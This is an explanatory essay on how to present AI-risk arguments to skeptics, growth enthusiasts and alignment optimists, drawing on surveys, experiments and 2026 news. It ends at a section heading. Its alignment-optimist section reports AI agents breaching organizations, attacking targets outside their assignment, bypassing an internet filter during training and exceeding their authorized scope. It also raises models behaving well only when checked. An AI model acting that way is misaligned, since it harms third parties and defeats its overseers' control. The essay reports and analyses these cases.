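# Communicating AI risk to audiences with different starting beliefs

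## The case for concern about AI and the points where listeners stop

Communicating AI risk means explaining the possible dangers of advanced AI to people who do not already worry about them, including legislators, engineers, investors and voters. Much of the argument concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

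Listeners outside the field disagree too, and for different reasons. Two people who dismiss the same warning may doubt different parts of it, so answering one person's doubt may not address the other's.

### A chain of four claims

The case for concern usually runs as follows.

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, is coming soon. This is the timing claim.
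2. Such a system may not pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Making it do so is the problem of alignment, so this is the alignment claim.
3. A misaligned system could do harm that nobody can reverse. This is the harm claim.
4. Slowing or regulating AI development is worth what it costs. This is the policy claim.

Near-term AGI skeptics reject the timing claim because they doubt that AGI, or its large effects on society, will come within about a decade. Alignment optimists expect powerful AI soon but reject the alignment claim because they think continued work can manage the problem. Growth enthusiasts reject the policy claim because they expect large gains from AI and see delay as the main danger.

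Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument more finely, into six premises covering the period up to 2070. They are that powerful, goal-directed AI becomes feasible; that people have strong incentives to build it; that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some misaligned systems seek power over humans; that this escalates to the full disempowerment of humanity; and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough credence and arrived at about 5% overall. Each credence assumes the earlier premises are true, so the credences multiply and moderate doubts compound. A reader who gives every premise 60% arrives at just under 5%, while one who gives every premise 90% arrives at 53%. Both would still have to be persuaded of the policy claim,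 which is not among the six premises.

Some advocates argue for concern without predicting a date. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim only that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, will come at some point. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reconstructs their reasoning. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, and engineers cannot tell from those numbers how it will behave. Training for success also produces goal-directed behavior, much as a chess engine comes to protect its queen. The goals may turn out strange, just as evolution favored organisms that survive and reproduce, and humans ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals could then think faster than people,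 copy itself and use technology they do not understand, so it would win any conflict.

Kraus accepts that the danger is serious but identifies three open questions. Alignment may be easier than the evolutionary analogy implies, because engineers can pause training, test a system and change it. A misaligned system may also fail to seize power, particularly if other AI systems monitor it and laboratories guard their equipment. And society may respond before superintelligence exists, as job losses or visible accidents alarm the public. This last possibility does not correspond neatly to any one link in the argument, because someone can accept that AGI is near and alignment is unsolved and still expect society to deal with the problem before superintelligence arrives.

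*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. It pairs 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions across speakers and traces each clash to its root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0% and values 11.1%. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a failure.

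Timing and alignment are separate stopping points in the same material. Ten speakers relied on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while six chains of reasoning relied on the idea that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Podcast guests are mostly experts or close to it, so the proportions may not hold for voters. The conclusions were also about how dangerous AI is rather than what governments should do, so they probably understate how much values affect whether people accept the policy claim.

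### Why one argument moves two listeners by different amounts

A small calculation makes the problem concrete. The numbers here are illustrative; no survey produced them. Let a listener's perceived risk be

P(AGI within ten years) × P(loss of control given AGI).

A skeptic gives AGI within ten years a probability of 0.05, and loss of control a probability of 0.30 if AGI does arrive. An alignment optimist gives the same two claims 0.80 and 0.05. Each hears two arguments, one about timing and one about control. The arguments are equally strong in the sense that each triples the odds of the claim it supports, where odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The timing argument raises the skeptic's odds on AGI from 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, to 0.158, which is a probability of 0.136. Multiplying by 0.30 gives a new perceived risk of 4.1%.

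| | Skeptic | Alignment optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk at the start | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| After the argument about timing | 4.1% (+2.6 points) | 4.6% (+0.6) |
| After the argument about control | 2.8% (+1.3 points) | 10.9% (+6.9) |

The timing argument raises the skeptic's perceived risk about four times as much as the optimist's, while the control argument raises the optimist's about five times as much as the skeptic's. Each probability limits how much an argument about the other can raise perceived risk. Even if the skeptic became certain that AGI would escape control, her perceived risk would reach only 5%, because she would still think AGI unlikely. The optimist's would also reach only 5% if he became certain that AGI was coming. A poll asking only for their overall risk estimates would show a 2.5-point difference, but not that they need different arguments.

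Real listeners rarely have numbers like these in mind. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability can hide this. Its example is a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer if the question is how confident to be that a star will come up, and four in six is reasonable if the question is whether one could. A skeptic's "5%" may likewise mean only that nothing she knows points to AGI. She could then change her estimate much more than the odds rule predicts, or not at all.

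The growth enthusiast weighs AGI's benefits as well as its risks. Suppose he counts AGI under human control as a gain of 1 unit and loss of control as a loss of 10, and thinks the probability of losing control is 0.05 if AGI comes. AGI would then be worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 units to him. If he gives even odds of AGI within ten years, its expected value is 0.225. If an argument leads him to triple those odds, the probability rises to 0.75 and the expected value to about 0.34. His estimate of the overall risk of losing control also rises, from 2.5% to 3.75%. But he has more to lose from delay, and if he doubts that going slower would make AGI much safer, he has a reason to ask for faster development.

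News about whether AI can be controlled can turn a good bet into a bad one, but news about when it will arrive can't, because timing scales the hoped-for gain and the feared loss together. An enthusiast who counts the gain as 1 unit and the loss as 10 breaks even when the probability of losing control is about 9%. Tripling the odds would raise the enthusiast's estimate from 5% to 13.6%, which is past that point. Someone who counted the loss as 100 units would break even at about 1%.

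### The parts of a message and what it can change

So far "an argument" has meant a bare claim, but an actual message also has a frame (the aspect of the subject that it puts first, such as jobs, children, national security or extinction), a messenger (the person or body that delivers it) and an ask (what it requests of the listener). For example, a retired general might tell a legislative committee that AI agents could break into military networks and that the government should license the most capable systems. The claim is about what AI agents can do, the frame is national security, the messenger is the general, and the ask is a licensing law. If a campaign replaces the general with a technology executive and also talks about jobs instead of networks, nobody can tell which change affected the audience's response.

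The message's effect on the listener needs the same care. It may change a belief, such as how likely she thinks AGI is. It may change how worried she is, which policies she supports, or the issue's salience, meaning how high she ranks it among her other concerns. It may also lead her to act, by writing to a legislator or changing her vote. One of these can change without the others. A voter may favor AI regulation in principle but rank it below twenty other issues. The growth enthusiast above came to think AGI more likely without becoming any keener on slowing it.

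In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022, *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*) found that changing one attitude did not necessarily change related attitudes, even among people whose opinions ordinarily went together. Evidence that a video raised concern about AI therefore does not show that it also raised support for a law.

### How a randomized message test works

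Researchers measure a message's effect by recording participants' starting beliefs and randomly assigning some of them to see the message. The others see nothing or something unrelated. Both groups then answer the same questions, and the difference between their average answers is the estimated effect.

Random assignment matters because the researcher can't observe how the same participant would answer both with and without the message. With enough participants, it makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics and prior opinion about AI. The researcher can then use the answers of the group that didn't receive the message to estimate how the other group would have answered without it.

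Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments of this kind with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and found that talk of catastrophe did not crowd out concern for present problems. In June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan for an experiment with 1,500 participants, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. One video explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can complement them, and the control video covers the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea in economics. The researchers planned to separately measure economic expectations, support for AI regulation, and whether participants opted in to an offer on upskilling, which is at least a small action.

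A test large enough to show that a message works can easily be far too small to show which audience it works better for, because comparing audiences takes many more participants than measuring one overall effect. For example, if a test assigns 1,000 participants to two equal groups and asks a yes-or-no question that splits respondents roughly evenly, the margin of error on the overall effect is about 6 points either way. If half the participants are skeptics and half are optimists, the margin on the difference between the two audiences' effects is about 12 points. Reducing that margin to 6 points takes 4,000 participants.

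An opinion poll measures what people think, so it cannot show what changed their minds. If people who have read about AI risk worry more, the reading may have worried them, or they may have read about it because they were already worried. Pollsters sometimes try to solve this by asking whether a piece of news made respondents more or less supportive of something. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows why that fails. In 2017 a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct had made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29% answered "more likely". Few of them can have become more supportive because of the allegations. Most were probably reporting that they supported him anyway.

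Graham and Coppock compared such answers with randomized experiments. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which recomputes figures in the paper from its original data, reports that the self-reported change had the opposite sign from the experimental estimate in 12 of 20 comparisons. It also includes a question about comments by the special counsel Robert Mueller, to which 58% of Democrats answered "more" when they got only the change question, compared with 42% when they could state their opinion first.

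Surveying an audience before and after an event is better than asking people to remember a change, but it still lacks a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses this method for a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to its message, and some may give the answer they think the organizers want. Focus groups have a similar limit. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In dial tests like these, participants turn a dial as they listen, which helps a campaign find phrases that listeners like or dislike but does not show what the same people would have thought had they heard nothing.

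Randomized tests are also limited because they usually measure answers minutes after showing participants a message they had little choice about seeing. Outside the experiment, people scroll past messages, hear rebuttals and forget what they saw.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Field's survey, published in January 2025, combines an opinion poll with a small randomized test. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded the study. Only 87 respondents continued into the final third of the questionnaire. Field defined AGI more strictly than most people do, as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

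Field describes two groups of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to hold the tool outlook, thinking that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. People with the agent outlook expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The groups also differed on when they wanted AGI, with the tool group preferring it sooner.

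These are correlations, and many respondents held a mixture of views. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least one respondent in five must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The safety concepts were the alignment problem, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on) and coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if humans were wiser and better informed). The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

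| Concept | Area | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| The alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
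| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. (Field's abstract says 21% "had heard of" it, but more than that knew the name.) Familiarity was lower in the group that saw AI as a tool. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Similarly, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning.

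Doubts about timing follow a different pattern. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Their agreement had no statistically significant correlation with familiarity with the alignment problem or instrumental convergence, but it rose with knowledge of Markov random fields, a fairly specialized statistical tool. This is consistent with different people doubting the timing claim and the alignment claim, though the sample is small and the answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

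Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, and that communicators should begin by explaining its concepts. But the correlations Field reports would also appear if people who already worry about AI then read about it. They are also weak. The strongest between a safety concept and a tool belief is −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

His randomized test bears more directly on whether reading changes minds. Each participant read one of four texts: an excerpt on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about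 22 per text, so comparing two groups' final answers could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.7 points on Field's five-point scale.

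## What the three audiences believe

People reject the timing claim for two reasons. Some think today's AI systems lack something that general intelligence requires. Others accept that the systems are improving fast but expect businesses, professions and governments to take decades to adopt them. A surprisingly strong test result challenges the first view but hardly affects the second.

### Skeptics who doubt the technology

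Yann LeCun calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). One of his older arguments is that their errors accumulate. A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Suppose each token has the same independent probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 tokens and below 1% after 5,000.

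The argument is weak because it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. A model that runs the code it has written can find what fails and fix it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as long as METR's tasks can reliably measure. That result would be very unlikely if errors compounded as the formula describes.

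LeCun argues from a comparison with children that text records too little about the physical world, and that AGI will need systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what their actions will do. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry around 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone, about as much as all the text in a large model's training data. Results in mathematics or programming barely test this argument, and a better test would be whether a robot can do housework in a house it has never seen.

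Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones. He wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If he is right, a high exam score may show only that the exam resembled the training data, so he should look instead to results on problems that are new to the model.

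ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests for this weakness by putting a system into small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Someone who shares Marcus's view can take the gap between those two scores as a sign that engineers supplied part of the generality. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is harder to explain that way. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% on a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The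 last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

These results make it much harder to claim that language models cannot handle anything new, but they do not settle whether such a model is AGI. Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026), and the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

Doubters now have a stronger case on reliability than on peak performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of new models, well behind the gains in capability. When agents repeated a task, they chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order. The newest models did improve at judging how likely they were to be right. These results are from February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the study with those models would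 be a fair test of what the doubters still believe.

Doubt about near-term AGI is also more common among experts than benchmark results might suggest. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding: AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The institute has also warned, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, the survey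 contradicts any advocate who tells a skeptic that experts agree AGI is imminent.

### Skeptics who expect slow adoption

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Derek Thompson explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that they grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet, so "normal" did not mean unimportant.

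They divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate these with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users learn to do things with it, such as making simple apps. Organizations, laws and habits then adapt, which usually takes longest. *Lab vs. Life* adds that the early stages also need feedback from the later ones, and cites Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for 20 years.

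Benchmarks measure progress only in the first stage, inventing the method. If, for illustration, the four stages take 1, 2, 5 and 10 years, inventing the method ten times faster would cut the total only from 18 years to 17.1. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this point even when it loses them support. Some readers moved toward their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they might not have fully understood it. The two expect impacts to be "slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether someone accepts their view.

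Data on how much people use AI should matter much more to them. According to the guide, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

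According to the guide, use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think. A single product change overcame a habit that people had seemed slow to change. If AI agents can increasingly make such changes for their users, some of the other barriers may be weaker than they appear.

An example from medicine is similarly ambiguous. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to an article in Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists. The clinic adopted AI quickly, and the job losses did not follow. That supports the comparison with earlier technologies, but it is weak evidence that adoption is slow.

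Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI, for reasons mostly unrelated to adoption. They think many limits on an AI system's power should lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think developers can control a system without first aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". According to the guide, a reader can coherently accept the economic argument and reject the safety argument.

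Thompson agrees that the economy of 2026, with ordinary growth and unemployment below 5%, looks like one absorbing a normal technology. But he fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in fields such as hacking and biology, and he thinks this justifies extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. In a May 2026 reply in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to change. They still prefer resilience, meaning defenses spread across society, to restrictions, because restrictions fall on companies rather than on the people who misuse their tools, and because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear controls depend on.

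The same newsletter shows that a striking demonstration does little to change their position. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that students often build simple operating systems, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work with little or no help for very long periods, which is compatible with their view.

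They say what would count against their thesis. In the guide, they acknowledge that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. They also repeat a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not plainly against anyone's interests, so the prediction still stands as worded, but it is harder to defend.

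Some critics think the disagreement is partly about the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting something very much like AGI within the next few decades. If that reading is right, he and many worried people disagree mainly about pace and control. The guide asks readers not to mistake its authors for AI skeptics, so advocates don't need to start by convincing those authors that AI is important.

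### Growth enthusiasts

Growth enthusiasts worry first about the people who will die if AI is delayed. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths "a form of murder". He also makes an economic argument, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If the public receives nearly all the rest, it also bears nearly all the economic cost of delay.

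About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only people alive today and weigh every death equally, a year's delay saves lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold rises to 0.375 points. Both thresholds are small, so an enthusiast who opposes delay on these grounds has to claim either that the danger is tiny or that waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it. Many claim the latter because they think engineers learn to make a technology safe by building and using it.

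The number of lives lost to a delay depends in turn on how fast society could have used the technology. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and object that such writers expect AGI simply to remove the faults of human institutions. A drug designed by AI must still go through trials, factories and hospitals. If those are the bottleneck, pausing work on more powerful models for a year might delay a cure by much less than a year, and reforming drug trials might save more lives than developing the models faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption therefore weakens the enthusiasts' case for speed, even though both camps usually oppose drastic regulation.

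Enthusiasts also appeal to the history of regulation. *Radical Optionality* describes the libertarian writer Adam Thierer's case for "permissionless innovation", under which governments would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. The argument is that governments have often done more harm than good by regulating new technologies, and that calls for early rules against speculative AI risks resemble those that led to overregulation of nuclear energy. Someone who holds this view may agree that AI is dangerous and still expect a proposed law to make matters worse. Evidence about how the law would work might answer that doubt, but more evidence of danger would not.

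Rivalry with China is a separate reason to move fast. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. A month later Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes policies that, in its view, hold back innovation or help China take the lead. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

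Enthusiasts argue that an American pause would reduce the danger only if China paused too. If China kept going, the world would face the same risk a little later, with a different government in charge of the technology. The strength of this argument depends on how much a lead is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. That makes a one-sided pause less useful, which supports the enthusiasts, but it also means that racing gains a lead of only a few months.

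Evidence of Chinese restraint is directly relevant to this argument but not to the argument about lives lost. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks fall far short of inspected limits on either country, so someone committed to beating China has little reason yet to change their mind. Someone who cares mainly about winning may also accept strict government control of AI laboratories if it keeps secrets from leaking, while someone who wants quick medical progress may hate such control.

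### Alignment optimists

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the alignment optimists' case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argued that developers can read every number inside an AI system, run it as many times as they like, and adjust all of those numbers toward the behavior they want, while parents and teachers can shape a child's character only from the outside, through words, rewards and punishments. They also expected models to learn human values early, because the text people write is full of them. They estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

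Yudkowsky and Soares reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because engineers cannot use those numbers to predict what a system will do. Both descriptions are accurate, since developers have complete access to a model's internals but only partly understand them. The dispute is over how far access can make up for poor understanding. Belrose and Pope think that training which rewards good behavior will usually produce a system with good aims, since hidden bad aims would serve no purpose in training. Their critics answer that a system could score just as well by behaving well whenever it expects someone to check.

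By 2026 the optimists could draw on several years of experience with deployed models. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, titled a January 2026 essay *Alignment Is Not Solved But It Increasingly Looks Solvable*. Developers can now use automated audits to search for bad behavior and measure how common it is, then train against it before the next release. Leike has also argued since 2022 that people need only align a system about as good at alignment research as they are, check its work, and let it help align its more capable successors, rather than align a superintelligence themselves.

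This plan relies on finding failures in time, but tests can miss rare ones. If an audit runs 1,000 independent tests and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. A company can fix a chatbot that is rude that often, but an agent that breaks into other computers may do damage before anyone notices. This bound holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

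Several developers reported in 2026 that their models had taken unauthorized actions. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

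An optimist can see much of this as a sign that the method works. The developers found the behavior, told the public, stopped a training run and held back a model. None of the harm was beyond repair. A faulty setup also explains part of what happened in Anthropic's tests, because it let the models reach real systems that the testers had meant to block.

Two facts fit that reading less well. First, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the developer was not the first to notice. Second, a newer model did worse than an older one in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models security tasks in a full simulation and counted how often they attacked targets outside their assignment by tampering with software that others relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra, tested before release and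 with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The safeguards might have stopped many of these attacks, but they work from outside the model, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in external controls more than the idea that each generation of models is better aligned.

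The public record may also be incomplete. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that European law may miss some serious incidents, and mentions two further cases from May and June 2026, one involving the software repository RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. If developers disclose only some failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure rate is falling.

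Serious misbehavior should worry an alignment optimist a great deal if it returns after developers have trained against it, or appears only after the audits are over. So should repeated increases like the one in the British test. An argument that AGI will arrive in 2028 rather than 2035 has less effect, because the optimist already expects AGI soon. It would have more effect if it also showed that developers will have too little time between generations to find and fix what went wrong.

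### How well the division fits the public

The three audiences correspond to positions in a debate among people who follow AI closely. Surveys that sort the wider public by attitude find other groups. The research group Diffusion surveyed 1,400 Californians in spring 2025 for its *California AI Compass* and about 2,800 British adults in December 2025 for its *UK Compass*. Both studies used statistical clustering, which groups people who answer many questions similarly.

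| Group | Share in California | Share in the UK | Have used AI (UK) | Concerned about AI (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 16% | 81% | 27% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | 13% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | – | – | – |
| Uncertain Middle | – | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | – | 24% | 31% | 83% |

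Diffusion built the British groups from people's concern, excitement and trust, and from their views on how fast AI was moving and who would gain. It did not use beliefs about when AGI will arrive or whether developers can align it, so its method could hardly have found near-term AGI skeptics or alignment optimists. Different questions would produce different groups, and the Seismic Foundation, which also studies opinion on AI, has its own set.

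The names can also mislead. Diffusion's Pragmatic Skeptics mostly doubt that AI will benefit people like them, and in Britain 75% of them think it is developing too fast. The name also covers different kinds of people in California and Britain. In California they are the youngest group, 69% have no college degree, and 58% have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In Britain they are the group with the most professionals and managers, and 82% have used AI.

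Market Optimists are the group most like the growth enthusiasts. In California, 72% of them are excited about AI's future, but 48% want strong laws to make AI safe, while 37% would trust companies to regulate themselves. Many people who look forward to AI are therefore open to some form of the policy claim. The combination is clearer among the Hopeful Regulators, of whom 68% are excited and 70% favor strong laws.

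The California study also suggests that the two arguments for speed appeal to different people. Diffusion asked how important it was for America to advance AI, and how important it was to do so before China does. When the question mentioned China, net importance (the share who thought it important minus the share who did not) fell from +77 to +44 among Market Optimists, but rose from −39 to +2 among Alarmed Populists, who are almost all worried about AI. The groups have only about 200 and 270 people, respectively. If half of each saw each wording, the margin of error on each change would be roughly 20 points, so the directions are probably right but the sizes are uncertain. Diffusion also had a campaigner's interest in the results, and describes the two groups it considers easiest to persuade as "our best bet for building momentum" toward regulation.

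One person can belong to two audiences. Like other near-term skeptics, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society within a decade, and they are nearly as confident as alignment optimists that people can control it. If an investor wants AGI quickly because he thinks developers can align it, bad news about alignment should weaken both his optimism and his enthusiasm.

Ordinary respondents also combine hope and worry. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 66% agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both. About 36% said that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, which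 is close to the growth enthusiasts' argument. Nearly half (49%) thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

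## How an argument that persuades one audience can lose another

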